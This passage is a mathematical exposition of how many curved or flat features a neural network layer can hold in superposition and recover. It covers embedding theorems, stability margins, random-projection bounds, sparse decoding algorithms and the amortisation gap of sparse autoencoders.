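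### When d exceeds 2s

To exclude every collision, one dictionary has to separate all pairs of codes at once. The differences between pairs of codes can form a set of dimension 2s, so the condition becomes d > 2s.

Barański, Gutman and Śpiewak (2018), in *A probabilistic Takens theorem*, trace the history of this condition. Whitney's embedding theorem of 1936 states that a generic smooth map places an s-dimensional manifold in 2s + 1 dimensions without self-crossings. Mañé's later theorem covers linear maps, the case needed here. If a bounded, closed set has upper Minkowski dimension below d/2, almost every linear map into d dimensions is one-to-one on it. Barański and colleagues prove that d need only exceed the set's dimension, rather than twice it, if one may ignore a set of probability zero.

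When two circles out of many are active, s = 2, and five dimensions are enough to exclude all collisions. In four dimensions, the surfaces from two different pairs of circles can meet at isolated points. The flat condition d ≥ 2kb would require eight dimensions.

Some sets need fewer dimensions than the bound requires. If the two active circles are known, for example, four dimensions suffice, even though the bound calls for more than 2s = 4. But Barański and colleagues point to s-dimensional sets that cannot be mapped continuously into 2s dimensions without self-crossings, so the bound cannot be lowered in general.

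The following table compares the flat and curved counts for a generic dictionary in a layer with 4,096 dimensions. Each entry is the largest number of features that can be active together if they all have the same shape and a fixed size. The last row is for a curve like the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with the six dimensions that hold most of its variance taken as its full span.

| Shape | r | b | No collisions, flat count | No collisions, curved count | Probability zero, flat count | Probability zero, curved count |
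|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1 | 2 | 1,024 | 2,047 | 2,047 | 4,095 |
| Sphere | 2 | 3 | 682 | 1,023 | 1,365 | 2,047 |
| Clifford torus | 2 | 4 | 512 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 2,047 |
| Curve in six dimensions | 1 | 6 | 341 | 2,047 | 682 | 4,095 |

The advantage is a factor of about b/r, so it is greatest for a curve that twists through many dimensions.

### Whether fewer than s dimensions can suffice

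Alberti and colleagues found that s is not a hard minimum for smooth sets in general, although one would expect d numbers to determine at most d free coordinates. They construct a function on the plane that has derivatives of every order, and a closed and bounded set of area 1/4 on which the function never takes the same value twice. A random point on the function's graph above that set has two intrinsic dimensions, but its height alone identifies it, so one linear measurement recovers it exactly.

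The set in this construction cannot contain even a tiny disc, because every continuous function on a disc repeats values. Barański, Gutman and Śpiewak (2023), in *Regularity of almost-surely injective projections in Euclidean spaces*, prove that when a distribution has dimension greater than d, almost every linear map into d dimensions fails to separate its points, even after one discards a set of probability zero. The counterexample therefore also depends on using one of the exceptional maps.

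Training might find an exceptional map, so a minimum that holds for every linear map would be more useful. Alberti and colleagues prove one for real-analytic sets, which are roughly those described by functions with convergent power series, such as sines, cosines and polynomials. If the code is spread continuously over an s-dimensional set of this kind, recovery requires d ≥ s for every linear map. With fewer dimensions, every decoder fails with probability one. Circles, spheres, helices and tori are all real-analytic, so no dictionary can make 5,000 active circles with freely varying angles recoverable from 4,096 dimensions. A feature in a trained network need not be exactly analytic, but measurements so far have given no evidence of the perforated sets that the counterexample needs.

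When d = s, recovery can succeed or fail, and the theorem of Alberti and colleagues does not settle which. Barański and colleagues compare a straight segment with a circle, both mapped to a line. Almost every linear map keeps the points of the segment distinct. The image of a circle is an interval whose ends come from two points on the circle, and each of the two arcs between those points covers the whole interval. Almost every value in the interval therefore comes from at least two points on the circle. Recovery fails in much the same way for two circles in a shared plane, where d = s = 2.

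Only continuous coordinates count towards s. The seven weekday rays that Gupta and colleagues propose would contribute one dimension, or none if their strength were fixed, because they would then reduce to seven points. Stotz and colleagues likewise find that a signal with only discrete values adds nothing to the required compression rate.

In principle, a single neuron could store any finite number of on/off features. With generic weights, every subset of active features gives a different sum, so s = 0 and one dimension (d = 1) is enough. But 50 such features have about 10¹⁵ possible sums, and telling them apart would take far more precision than a network's activations have. The threshold s is therefore a limit on unique recovery with unlimited precision, and a poor measure of how many features a layer can usefully store.

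### The effect of a free amplitude

All the savings so far assume that each circle has a known, constant size. If the network can also vary the feature's strength, the circle becomes a ring or disc with r = b = 2, so s becomes kb and the advantage over the flat count disappears.

In the three-dimensional example, the first axis lies in both planes. If the radii are free, we can add any number t to the first coordinate of u and subtract t from the first coordinate of w. Both vectors stay in their planes and their sum does not change, so every activation has infinitely many codes. Now s = 4 exceeds d = 3, so by the analytic converse no decoder can succeed with positive probability. In four dimensions with independent planes, the code is still unique, because the argument for uniqueness does not depend on the radii.

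Even a small variation in strength has this effect on the theorem, because a ring has Minkowski dimension 2 however thin it is. The effect in practice can be much smaller. If both radii vary by one per cent, a typical activation in three dimensions has a continuous family of codes, but t must stay small to keep u and w in their rings. Away from the old collision curves, the contributions are usually still determined to within a few hundredths of a unit.

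Allowing amplitude to vary adds one dimension per feature, which for some shapes brings the count up to the full span. A circle goes from one dimension to two and a sphere from two to three, so both reach their full span. The curve that spans six dimensions goes from one to only two. A layer with 4,096 dimensions could then have 2,047 such curves active with zero probability of collision, still about three times the flat count of 682. For a Clifford torus, which spans four dimensions, a shared amplitude for its two circles raises the count from two to three, and separate amplitudes raise it to four.

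For language models, it is probably safer to assume that a feature's amplitude is free to vary. Gurnee and colleagues include strength in their definition of a feature. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) fits groups of atoms to activations and uses the length of a group's contribution to measure how strongly the feature is present, separately from the contribution's position on the manifold. That length has to vary to measure strength. To claim the lower count for a circle, an investigator would first have to show that its radius hardly changes between inputs.

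### From the theorems to a trained network

Alberti et al. and Stotz et al. prove that a suitable decoder exists but state that they do not supply one. The decoder in their proofs returns an admissible code that matches the activation, but they do not explain how to find that code.

Recovering the angles can be hard even when the support is known. The three-dimensional example extends to k circles of radius 1, each in a plane spanned by a shared axis and an axis of its own. The layer then has d = k + 1 dimensions, one more than s. The coordinate along each circle's own axis is the sine of its angle, which determines the cosine up to sign. The coordinate along the shared axis is the sum of all k cosines. Decoding therefore means choosing a sign for each of k known magnitudes so that they add up to a known total.

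By the theorem, exactly one choice is correct for almost all angles. But finding it is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard. With 50 circles there are about 10¹⁵ sign patterns, and neighbouring totals are on average less than 10⁻¹³ apart, so rounding error alone would hide the right one. If the layer had 100 dimensions, all 50 planes could be independent and a single matrix multiplication would recover every contribution. Using curvature to save dimensions can therefore make recovery require much more computation and precision.

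Shi and colleagues argue that claims about superposition need separate tests of geometry and of recovery. For a curved feature, a plot of averaged activations may establish that the feature is a circle, which determines r and b, but it doesn't show whether a given decoder can read the angle while other features are active. The theorems also assume that the manifolds and their positions in the layer are known.

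Another difficulty is that a result for "almost every dictionary" may not cover the one that training produces. Suppose training places two circular features in the same plane of a 4,096-dimensional layer. The width is far above 2s = 4, yet a typical sum still has two decompositions, as in the two-dimensional case, because the other 4,094 dimensions contain no information about either feature. Randomly drawn planes coincide with probability zero, but training may favour this arrangement, as the ring of months in Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder suggests. The separation theorem does not cover this case, because the second plane is one of the exceptions for the first.

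If the planes of two circles are known, one can compute the rank of four vectors, two spanning each plane, instead of relying on genericity. If the rank is 4, every sum is unique. If it is 3, the planes share a line, and collisions have probability zero as long as the radii are fixed and the angles vary continuously. If it is 2, the planes coincide and the elbow ambiguity returns. However, the computed rank for real features will almost always be 4, even when the two planes are so close that a slight disturbance could exchange one elbow position for the other. The check also covers only one pair of circles at a time. If any two of 16,384 circles may be active, comparing each pair with every other pair would take about 9 × 10¹⁵ tests.

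## Noise, near-collisions and the width needed for stable recovery

Very little noise can prevent recovery of a decomposition that is unique in theory. When the circles of radius 2 and 1 shared a plane, the sums (2, 0) + (0, 1) and (1.2, 1.6) + (0.8, −0.6) gave the same activation. Tilting the smaller circle's plane so that every vector in it turns by one degree moves the two activations only 0.03 apart, although the larger circle's contributions to them differ by 1.8. Noise of length 0.016, less than one per cent of the activation's length, can then make the wrong decomposition fit better than the right one.

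### The stability margin

Recovery is stable if admissible codes that are far apart always produce activations that are far apart. With perpendicular unit vectors as the columns of each block, the margin is the largest number γ for which

‖Dz − Dz′‖ ≥ γ‖z − z′‖ for every two admissible codes z and z′

For flat features, z − z′ can be any code with at most 2k active blocks, so this is the block version of the condition that Peng and colleagues state for single directions. A finite list of flat features without collisions always has γ > 0, but γ can be arbitrarily small.

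The margin γ determines how much noise a decoder can tolerate. Suppose x = Dz + e, where e has length ε, and a decoder returns the admissible code whose activation is nearest to x. The true code's activation is ε away from x, so the returned code's activation is at most ε away too. The two activations are within 2ε of each other, so the codes are within 2ε/γ of each other. *Sampling and reconstructing signals from a union of linear subspaces* (Blumensath, 2018) proves a bound of this kind for any union of subspaces. It counts any part of the signal outside the union as noise, so an omitted feature has the same effect as noise. If γ is 0.2, leaving out a contribution of length 0.1 can change the recovered contributions by up to 1.

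No decoder can improve on this by more than a factor of two in the worst case. Suppose two codes have activations as close as the margin allows, and the noise moves either activation to the midpoint between them. The decoder receives the same vector in both cases, so its error for at least one of the codes is at least half the distance between them, which equals ε/γ.

Much of the literature uses the restricted isometry property, which also limits how far D can stretch a code. D has this property with constant δ < 1 if

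(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for every v with at most 2k nonzero entries. The block form asks for the same inequalities only when v has at most 2k nonzero blocks. Either version gives a margin of at least √(1 − δ) for the codes it covers, and some decoding algorithms work only if δ is well below 1.

In the small dictionary with four dimensions and three blocks, two codes collide if any two columns may be active, so no δ below 1 exists. If only one block may be active, Eldar and Mishali calculate that the block property holds with δ = 0.966. Every code is unique, but the margin is only about 0.18. For example, block 1 can produce (0, 2, 3, 1) and block 2 can produce (0, 2, 3, 0). These vectors have lengths of about 3.7 and 3.6, yet noise of length 0.5 can move either one to the midpoint between them.

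### Error between nearly aligned subspaces

The smallest principal angle θ between two subspaces is the smallest angle between a vector in one and a vector in the other. Its cosine is the block coherence of the pair. For blocks 1 and 2 above, θ is about 15.5 degrees.

Suppose both subspaces are active and contribute along unit vectors u and w that meet at this angle, so x = au + cw + e. A change in c can imitate any part of u that lies along w. Only the component of u perpendicular to w, which has length sin θ, carries separate information about a. To find a, a decoder has to divide by sin θ, so noise of length ε in that perpendicular direction changes its answer by

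ε / sin θ

The noise doubles at 30 degrees, grows almost sixfold at 10 degrees, and grows 57-fold at one degree.

Random noise typically causes a smaller error than this worst case. In 4,096 dimensions, noise with no preferred direction has a typical component of 1/64 of its length along any given direction. If its total length is 0.1 and θ is one degree, the typical error in a is about 0.09, compared with 5.7 if all the noise pointed in the worst direction. But the leftovers in a real activation include omitted features, and one of these could point close to the worst direction on every input where it is active.

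### The width of a random dictionary

A random dictionary gives a useful estimate of how many dimensions a layer needs for a positive margin. Let the entries of D be independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d, so that each column has a length of about one. Choose any 2k blocks. The least factor by which their 2kb columns stretch a code is their smallest singular value. Eldar and Mishali use a bound by Davidson and Szarek, according to which this value falls below

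1 − √(2kb/d) − t

with probability at most exp(−dt²/2). The term √(2kb/d) appears because even random columns become hard to separate when their number approaches d.

The dictionary must work for all C(G, 2k) choices of blocks, where C(G, 2k) is the number of ways to choose 2k blocks from G. The probability that at least one choice fails is at most C(G, 2k) times exp(−dt²/2), which is small once d is somewhat larger than (2/t²) log C(G, 2k). Both requirements hold if d is a large enough multiple of

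kb + log C(G, k)

Replacing 2k by k changes each term by at most a factor of two. The first term is the number of values needed to describe the contributions once the support is known. The second term accounts for not knowing the support. It is a logarithm because the chance of failure for one support shrinks exponentially as d grows, so each extra dimension multiplies the number of supports that can be handled by a fixed factor.

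Grouping atoms into blocks can greatly reduce the second term. For example, a dictionary might have one million blocks of b = 3 atoms each, with 100 blocks active. Without the grouping, the same dictionary has three million atoms, of which 300 are active.

| | Atoms in blocks | Separate atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Active units | 100 of 1,000,000 | 300 of 3,000,000 |
| Values to recover, kb | 300 | 300 |
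| Support term, in natural-log units | about 1,020 | about 3,060 |
| Sum | about 1,320 | about 3,360 |

The sums leave out constant factors, so they can be compared with each other but don't give actual widths. Each active block adds about ten units for its position in the list and three for its values. Separate atoms add ten units each for their positions, which triples the support term. Doubling the number of blocks to two million would add only about 70 units.

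With the constants restored, the argument guarantees a positive margin above roughly 7,400 dimensions for the blocks and 17,200 for the separate atoms. Uniqueness without noise needs only 600 dimensions in both cases. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the argument covers about 50 active blocks, compared with 682 under the noiseless condition. A better proof might lower the required dimensions, but it could not remove the logarithm, since Blumensath and Davies show that a stable inverse requires it.

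Recovering the contributions accurately does not guarantee the correct support. If a weak feature is active, a decoder can replace it with a different weak feature and still return a code close to the true one. Wimalajeewa, Eldar and Varshney (2013), in *Subspace Recovery from Structured Union of Subspaces*, analyse a decoder that compares every possible support under Gaussian noise. With random measurements, it finds the right one reliably in large problems if d exceeds

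kb + C log(G − k) / SNR

where C is a constant and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio of the weakest active block. Halving that block's strength cuts its SNR to a quarter and quadruples the second term. The weakest feature therefore sets the width needed to identify all of them.

### Reach, volume and random projections

For a curved feature, the width also depends on the manifold's size and shape. *Random Projections of Smooth Manifolds* (Baraniuk and Wakin, 2006) measures shape by the reach τ, the largest distance within which every point off the manifold has a unique nearest point on it. The reach is small if the manifold bends sharply or if two stretches far apart along it pass close to each other in space. A circle's reach is its radius, because the centre is equally close to every point on the circle. The volume V measures size, and is the length of a curve, the area of a surface, or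 the equivalent in higher dimensions.

Baraniuk and Wakin consider a random projection of an r-dimensional manifold from N dimensions to d. They show that, after rescaling, the projection preserves all distances on the manifold to within a factor of 1 ± δ with high probability if

d ≥ C (r/δ²) log(NVR / (τδ))

Here C depends on the allowed failure probability, and R measures how efficiently small patches cover the manifold. For features in a layer, the manifold is the set of codes for one support, and the dictionary replaces the projection.

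The proof replaces the manifold with a fine grid of points and tangent vectors. At spacing T, the grid needs on the order of V/Tʳ points. A random projection preserves the distances between finitely many points if d is a large enough multiple of the logarithm of their number, and the logarithm of V/Tʳ is log V + r log(1/T). The reach limits how much the manifold can bend between grid points, so the result extends to the points in between, but a smaller reach requires a finer grid.

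Baraniuk and Wakin contrast their bound with Whitney's theorem, which needs only 2r + 1 dimensions but does not guarantee stability. Eftekhari and Wakin (2013), in *New Analysis of Manifold Embeddings and Signal Recovery from Compressive Measurements*, illustrate the difference with a pulse that can shift in time. Its possible positions trace a curve in 1,024 dimensions. Three random measurements were enough to keep all points on the curve distinct, but the embedding became much more stable with more measurements.

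Eftekhari and Wakin also remove the dependence on N and give explicit constants. For distortions of at most one third, it is enough that

d ≥ (18/δ²) [24r + 2r log(√r / (τδ²)) + log(2V²)]

provided that the manifold is large enough relative to its reach and the permitted failure probability is not extremely small. Volume and reach enter only through the ratio V/τʳ, so enlarging the whole manifold makes no difference. For a single curve with a reach of 1 and a length of 100, the formula asks for about 6,200 dimensions at δ = 1/3.

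A bound this large is of little use for a layer with 4,096 dimensions. *Random projections of random manifolds* (2016) gives much tighter but approximate bounds for typical members of a random family of manifolds. However, the required dimension must still depend to some extent on the manifold's shape. *Lower Bounds on the Low-Distortion Embedding Dimension of Submanifolds of Rn* (Iwen, Schmidt and Tavakoli, 2021) proves a lower limit on the embedding dimension in terms of reach, volume, diameter and intrinsic dimension. This limit applies to any low-distortion map, including nonlinear ones.

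For circles, curvature no longer reduces the number of dimensions needed once we require a margin. The difference between two points on a unit circle can be any vector in its plane of length up to 2. When k circles are active, the differences between codes with the same support therefore point in every direction of their 2k-dimensional span. The margin for these codes is the same as if each circle filled its plane. It is zero when d < 2k, even though k + 1 dimensions are enough to make the probability of a collision zero. A curve that twists through six dimensions can keep a positive margin in fewer than six, because the directions between pairs of its points form only a two-dimensional family.

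### Sums of incoherent manifolds

*Signal Recovery on Incoherent Manifolds* (Hegde and Baraniuk, 2012) studies sums of one point from each of two manifolds. It defines the incoherence ν as the supremum of the absolute inner product between unit vectors along chords, one from each manifold. If ν < 1, each sum comes from only one pair of points.

Their inequalities also give a margin. Suppose the two contributions change by p and q. The activation then changes by p + q, and

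‖p + q‖² ≥ ‖p‖² + ‖q‖² − 2ν‖p‖‖q‖ ≥ (1 − ν)(‖p‖² + ‖q‖²)

so the margin is at least √(1 − ν). For two full circles, ν is the cosine of the smallest principal angle between their planes, because each circle has chords in every direction of its plane.

Parts of circles can have a smaller ν than full circles. Suppose two 60-degree arcs lie in the same plane, one centred at the top of its circle and the other at the right-hand side. The chords of the top arc are within 30 degrees of horizontal, and those of the right-hand arc are within 30 degrees of vertical. The smallest angle between the two sets is 30 degrees, so ν = 0.87 and the margin is at least 0.37. A feature that uses only part of its circle can therefore be separable in a plane where a full circle would not be.

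Hegde and Baraniuk prove that the number of random measurements needed for two such manifolds grows with the sum of their intrinsic dimensions, up to logarithmic factors. In one experiment, they added a disc and a square at unknown positions in a noisy image of 4,096 pixels. Their algorithm recovered both shapes from 50 random measurements. The positions have four coordinates in total, so 50 measurements is far more than the noiseless threshold, but little more than one per cent of the number of pixels. In principle, the method extends to more than two manifolds if they are all jointly incoherent.

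### Loss of stability when two arms align

Two full circles in the same plane have ν = 1, and the activation behaves like the tip of a robot arm with links of lengths 2 and 1. Suppose other information settles which way the elbow bends. The remaining error still depends strongly on the elbow angle ψ, the angle between the two links. The distance of the tip from the origin is

‖x‖ = √(5 + 4 cos ψ)

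Shortening the distance ‖x‖ by 0.01 changes ψ by about 0.6 degrees when the links are perpendicular and by about 10 degrees when they are aligned. Near alignment, ‖x‖ is approximately 3 − ψ²/3, with ψ in radians, so the error in ψ grows with the square root of the noise. Reducing the noise by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the error by only a factor of 10.

Stotz and colleagues prove a general guarantee of this weaker kind. For large signals and widths above the dimension threshold, a decoder exists whose error, for all but a small fraction of codes, is at most a constant times ε^β, for any β below 1 − s/d. If d is twice s, β must be less than 1/2. If d is only ten per cent larger than s, β must be less than 0.091. Reducing the noise by a factor of one million then lowers the guaranteed error by a factor of less than four. The guarantee therefore provides almost no tolerance for noise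 at widths just above the noiseless threshold, though a particular dictionary may do better.

### The margin of a trained layer

Almost all of these width estimates are for random maps. They may not hold for a trained dictionary, so an investigator has to measure its margin. As with the spark, finding the exact margin requires searching over sets of columns, and Eldar and Mishali computed exact constants by brute force only for small matrices.

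Block coherence gives a lower limit that is easy to compute. Adding up the largest possible overlaps between 2k blocks gives

γ² ≥ 1 − (2k − 1)μ_B

With μ_B = 0.02 and ten active features, γ is at least 0.79. With 26 active features, the right-hand side of the inequality is negative, so the bound is useless.

An investigator can find an upper limit on the margin by sampling sets of blocks, computing the smallest singular value of each set, and keeping the lowest. This can prove that the margin is small, but in practice it cannot prove that the margin is large. Sets taken from pairs of real activations are the most relevant, because a near-collision between features that never occur in such activations may not matter.

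The noise level is also uncertain. The residual is the part of an activation that the recovered features don't account for. If the decoder finds the best fit, the noise is at least as long as the residual. It may be longer, because the decoder may have fit some of the noise by changing the feature values. When the margin is small, these changes can be large even if the residual is close to zero.

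## What linear readouts, sparse optimisation and trained encoders can recover

The stability bounds assume a decoder that compares the activation with every admissible code, which is impossible at realistic sizes. A practical decoder may be a single matrix multiplication, a search run from scratch on each activation, or a trained network that approximates such a search. These decoders differ widely in what they recover, even when the dictionary is known exactly.

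### One linear map

A linear readout gives each feature i a fixed vector qᵢ and estimates its value as the inner product of qᵢ and x. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask how wide a layer must be for such a readout to work. Their features are single directions (b = 1) with values between −1 and 1, and the designer may choose both the directions and the readout vectors. They require the estimate of every feature, active or not, to lie within ε of its true value for every code with at most k active features.

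If features have random directions and each is read along its own direction, a width of order k² log G / ε² is enough to keep interference below ε when k of G features are active. If the coherence is below ε/k, each active feature adds less than ε/k to any other feature's estimate, so the total interference stays below ε. With the constants from the proof, 32,768 features and ε = 1/2 require about 4,200 dimensions for five active features and 16,600 for ten. A circle contributes two values, so treating k circles as 2k directions quadruples the width.

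No cleverer linear design does much better. Garg and colleagues prove that, for fixed ε, the width must be at least of order

(k² / log k) · log(G/k)

provided that ε > √5 · k^1.5 / √G. With one million features and ε = 1/2, this condition allows up to 36 active features.

The proof has to cover readout vectors that differ from the feature directions, because two features separated by a narrow angle can still have perfect readouts if each readout vector is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. Garg and colleagues therefore study the G × G matrix of inner products between readout vectors and feature directions. Its rank is at most d, and its diagonal entries must be close to 1. By a theorem of Noga Alon, such a matrix must have a large off-diagonal entry if its rank is low, and the same holds within every sufficiently large subset of the features. A counting argument then shows that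 some readout vector has inner products of magnitude greater than ε/k with at least 2k other features. At least k of these inner products have the same sign, so switching on those k features shifts the estimate by more than ε.

Sparse optimisation recovers the code exactly with a width of order k log(G/k). For one million features with 36 active, leaving out constants, the expressions for linear readouts and sparse optimisation come to about 3,700 and 370. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for 100 active features as about 20,000 and 920, and a typical layer, with 4,096 dimensions, falls between them. That example illustrates the trend but falls outside the lower bound's condition, which would require ε > 2.2, while always answering zero already achieves an error of 1.

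### Adding a threshold

Most neural network layers, including the encoder of a sparse autoencoder, follow the linear map with a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The earlier example of two features that point in opposite directions along one line shows how much this can help. Let f₁ and f₂ each be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently, so that

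x = f₁ − f₂

The variance of x is twice that of f₁, and its covariance with f₁ equals the variance of f₁. The squared correlation is therefore 1/2, so no linear decoder can exceed R² = 1/2 for either feature, however small p is.

A ReLU decoder returns max(0, x) for the first feature and max(0, −x) for the second. It is wrong only when both features are active, because they then cancel and x = 0. This has probability p², so Shi and colleagues obtain

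R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p / (1 − p)

This is 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01. The linear decoder is better only when p exceeds one third.

This success depends on averaging over inputs. If both features may be active, the activation 0 has two admissible codes, and every decoder fails on one of them. In the worst case, the threshold helps little. Garg and colleagues consider features that are either on or off, and a decoder that applies a bias and an increasing activation function to each linear readout. For k < √G, classifying every feature correctly needs a width of the same order as their linear lower bound. An increasing function preserves the order of its inputs, so if its output separates "on" from "off", a cut-off on the linear readout would too.

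### Searching for a sparse code

Basis pursuit finds the code with the smallest sum of absolute values among all codes z with Dz = x. Minimising the number of nonzero entries would require a search over supports, but the sum of absolute values is convex, so standard optimisation software finds the global minimum. Basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse code if the dictionary has the restricted isometry property with a small enough constant, as a random dictionary does at widths of order k log(G/k).

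Suppose the true code for the three colour vectors is (1, 0.2, 0). Every other code for the same activation is this one with some number t added to all three entries. If amounts must be non-negative, t can only be positive, which increases the sum, so basis pursuit returns the true code. If negative amounts are allowed, it returns (0.8, 0, −0.2), whose absolute values sum to 1 instead of 1.2. The decoder therefore needs the same sign restriction that made the code unique.

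With noise, one usually minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

where a larger λ gives a sparser code. This is the lasso, and FISTA is a fast algorithm for solving it. Each iteration computes the residual x − Dz, changes the code in the direction that reduces this residual fastest, and moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. FISTA also carries over some momentum from the previous step. An atom can enter the support and leave it again later, so the algorithm can correct early mistakes. Barin Pacela and colleagues put the cost at 100 to 300 iterations, each of which updates the whole code. The penalty also pulls the recovered values towards zero, even when the support is correct.

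Greedy methods build the support one atom at a time. Matching pursuit picks the atom with the largest inner product with the residual, subtracts its contribution and repeats, without refitting earlier coefficients. For x = a₁ + 0.5a₂, where the atoms have an inner product of 0.6, its first two steps give a₁ a coefficient of 1.3 and a₂ a coefficient of 0.32. Orthogonal matching pursuit refits all the chosen coefficients by least squares after each choice, so it recovers the correct values of 1 and 0.5.

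Refitting doesn't remove an atom chosen by mistake. Suppose x = a₁ + a₂ with a₁ and a₂ perpendicular, and a third atom has an inner product of 0.65 with each. The third atom's inner product with x is 1.3, while each true atom's is 1, so orthogonal matching pursuit picks the third atom first. If it stops after two atoms, the support is wrong, although the three atoms are linearly independent and basis pursuit would return the right code. Low coherence excludes such cases, and the earlier condition k < ½(1 + 1/μ) is sufficient for both methods to recover the right code.

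The group lasso adapts the lasso to blocks by penalising the sum of the block lengths ‖zᵢ‖. The shrinking step then shortens each block as a whole and sets it to zero if it is short enough. This suits circles better than the ordinary lasso does, because the group penalty is the same at every angle. The ordinary penalty favours angles near the axes, since the absolute values of cos θ and sin θ sum to 1 on the axes and to 1.41 halfway between them.

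The group lasso requires knowing which atoms form each block, and the blocks must be well separated. Eldar and Mishali prove recovery when the block restricted isometry constant δ is below √2 − 1, about 0.41. Their small dictionary of three blocks has δ = 0.966, so the guarantee does not cover it, although one could find its codes by trying each block in turn. The group lasso also treats a circle as a full plane, so it cannot use a known radius.

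Iterative projection can use any set of admissible codes. Blumensath analyses the update

z ← P(z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz))

where η is a step size and P replaces a code with the nearest admissible one. For sparse codes, P keeps the k largest entries, and for flat features it keeps the k longest blocks. Suppose D multiplies the squared length of every difference between admissible codes by a factor between α and β. If β ≤ 1/η < 1.5α, the iterations reach an error of the same order as that of the best-fitting code. In terms of the restricted isometry constant, δ must be below 0.2, half of what the group lasso allows.

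Blumensath notes that the proof holds for arbitrary sets, not only unions of subspaces. For k active circles of equal radius, P is easy to compute by keeping the k longest blocks and rescaling each to that radius. But as with the margin γ, knowing the radius does not improve α among codes with the same support.

### Wrong solutions on curved sets

Outside the range of these guarantees, projection onto curved sets can stop at a wrong answer even when the correct one is unique and there is no noise. Take the earlier pair of circles in three dimensions, one of radius 2 in the plane of the first two axes and one of radius 1 in the plane of the first and third. Let

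x = (1.1, 1.67, 0) + (−1, 0, 0) = (0.1, 1.67, 0)

Suppose the decoder's current guess for the smaller contribution is (1, 0, 0). The best point on the larger circle is then (−0.95, 1.76, 0). Given this point, the best choice on the smaller circle is still (1, 0, 0), so neither update changes anything. The residual has length only 0.10, but the larger contribution is wrong by 2.05. Any small change to either angle makes the fit worse. To reach the right solution, the decoder would have to move both points to the other side of their circles at once.

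The basis pursuit and lasso problems avoid such traps because their allowed codes form convex sets, so the straight line between any two codes stays in the set. A straight line between two points on a circle leaves the circle. Filling in the circle would make the set convex but discard the known radius, which made the three-dimensional decomposition unique.

Hegde and Baraniuk give conditions that rule out the wrong solutions. Their algorithm adds the current residual to the estimate of each contribution, then projects each result onto that contribution's manifold. An incoherence ν below 1 is enough for uniqueness, but their convergence proof needs ν < 1/11, even without noise or compression. For two full circles, the proof therefore applies only if the planes are within about five degrees of perpendicular. Blumensath's general condition, applied to the same sum, would relax the requirement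 to ν < 1/5. When ν is at least 1/5 but below 1, a unique answer exists, but neither theorem guarantees that projection finds it.

Starting from several initial guesses can help when few features are active. But k circles may each have two positions to try, giving the same 2ᵏ combinations as in the subset-sum problem.

### The amortisation gap

A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with a single formula,

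z = σ(Wx + c)

where W and the bias c are learned and σ is a threshold function. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes this as amortised sparse inference, because one encoder, trained once, takes the place of a separate optimisation for every activation. The amortisation gap is the resulting loss of accuracy. It vanishes only if the encoder is flexible enough, and well enough trained, to return an optimal sparse code each time.

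The usual encoder, a linear map followed by a nonlinearity, cannot recover all sparse codes when two or more features can be active and the layer has fewer dimensions than features. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove this in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. The result holds even for dictionaries with the restricted isometry property, where basis pursuit would succeed. Such an encoder can still do well on a narrower distribution of codes.

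The colour vectors make the obstacle visible. With non-negative amounts and at most two active colours, the exact amount of red is

max(0, x₁ + |x₂|/√3)

where x₁ and x₂ are the coordinates of the activation. One linear map followed by a ReLU cannot produce this, because its slope is the same wherever it is active, while the correct slope changes with the sign of x₂. An extra hidden layer could compute |x₂| and solve the problem exactly. For the code (1, 0.2, 0), an encoder that uses the colour vectors themselves as weights has inputs 0.9, −0.3 and −0.6 to its ReLUs, and so misses the second colour altogether. Keeping the two largest values would identify the right colours but give the wrong amounts.

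O'Neill and colleagues tested more expressive encoders on artificial data with known codes and reported substantial gains for a small increase in computation. They also trained encoders with hidden layers on activations from GPT-2 and found the resulting features more interpretable.

### Encoder or dictionary

A sparse autoencoder learns both a dictionary and an encoder, and either can cause a failure. Barin Pacela and colleagues used artificial data to separate these two causes. Each input had k active features with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a random matrix compressed the full list of features into fewer dimensions. All the features were single directions, so the experiments do not test curved features.

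To test new combinations of features, they let the first feature appear in training only alongside features from the first half of the list, and in the held-out test only alongside features from the second half. They varied the number of features from 50 to 10,000, the number of training examples from 100 to 100,000, the number of active features and the width of the layer. Their main score was the average correlation between each true feature and the code entry matched to it, where 1 means perfect recovery up to order and scale. They also trained a classifier on each method's codes to predict whether the first feature exceeded 0.5.

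With the true dictionary, FISTA scored at least 0.95 on familiar combinations at every number of features, and the classifier reached about 97 per cent accuracy on new ones. Recovery improved abruptly once the width passed roughly 2k ln(G/k), as sparse optimisation theory predicts. Sparse autoencoders levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5 in the same tests, even at widths well above this threshold.

The researchers then kept each autoencoder's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. For comparison, they learned another dictionary by alternating between FISTA and dictionary updates.

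| Dictionary | Decoder | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|
| True dictionary | FISTA | 0.95 or higher |
| Learned by alternating updates | FISTA | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| Learned by the autoencoder | FISTA | 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Learned by the autoencoder | Its own encoder | 0.15 to 0.4 |

Replacing the encoder therefore helped little, and Barin Pacela and colleagues identify the dictionary as the main problem. Many of its atoms pointed in the wrong directions, and correcting their lengths made no difference. Their main text describes no meaningful improvement from the new encoder, although their appendix describes a consistent one. The clearest numbers are for 5,000 features, where adjusting λ raised the score from 0.25 to 0.4 for some autoencoders, about a fifth of the way to the score with the true dictionary.

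TopK autoencoders, which keep only the K largest values, were an exception on small problems. With 100 features, they learned a nearly correct dictionary, whose atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true directions. FISTA started from this dictionary scored 0.87 on new combinations and reached 0.94 after five rounds of dictionary updates, while a random start needed about 50 rounds. Much of the failure lay in the TopK encoder, as only 49 per cent of the features it switched on were truly active.

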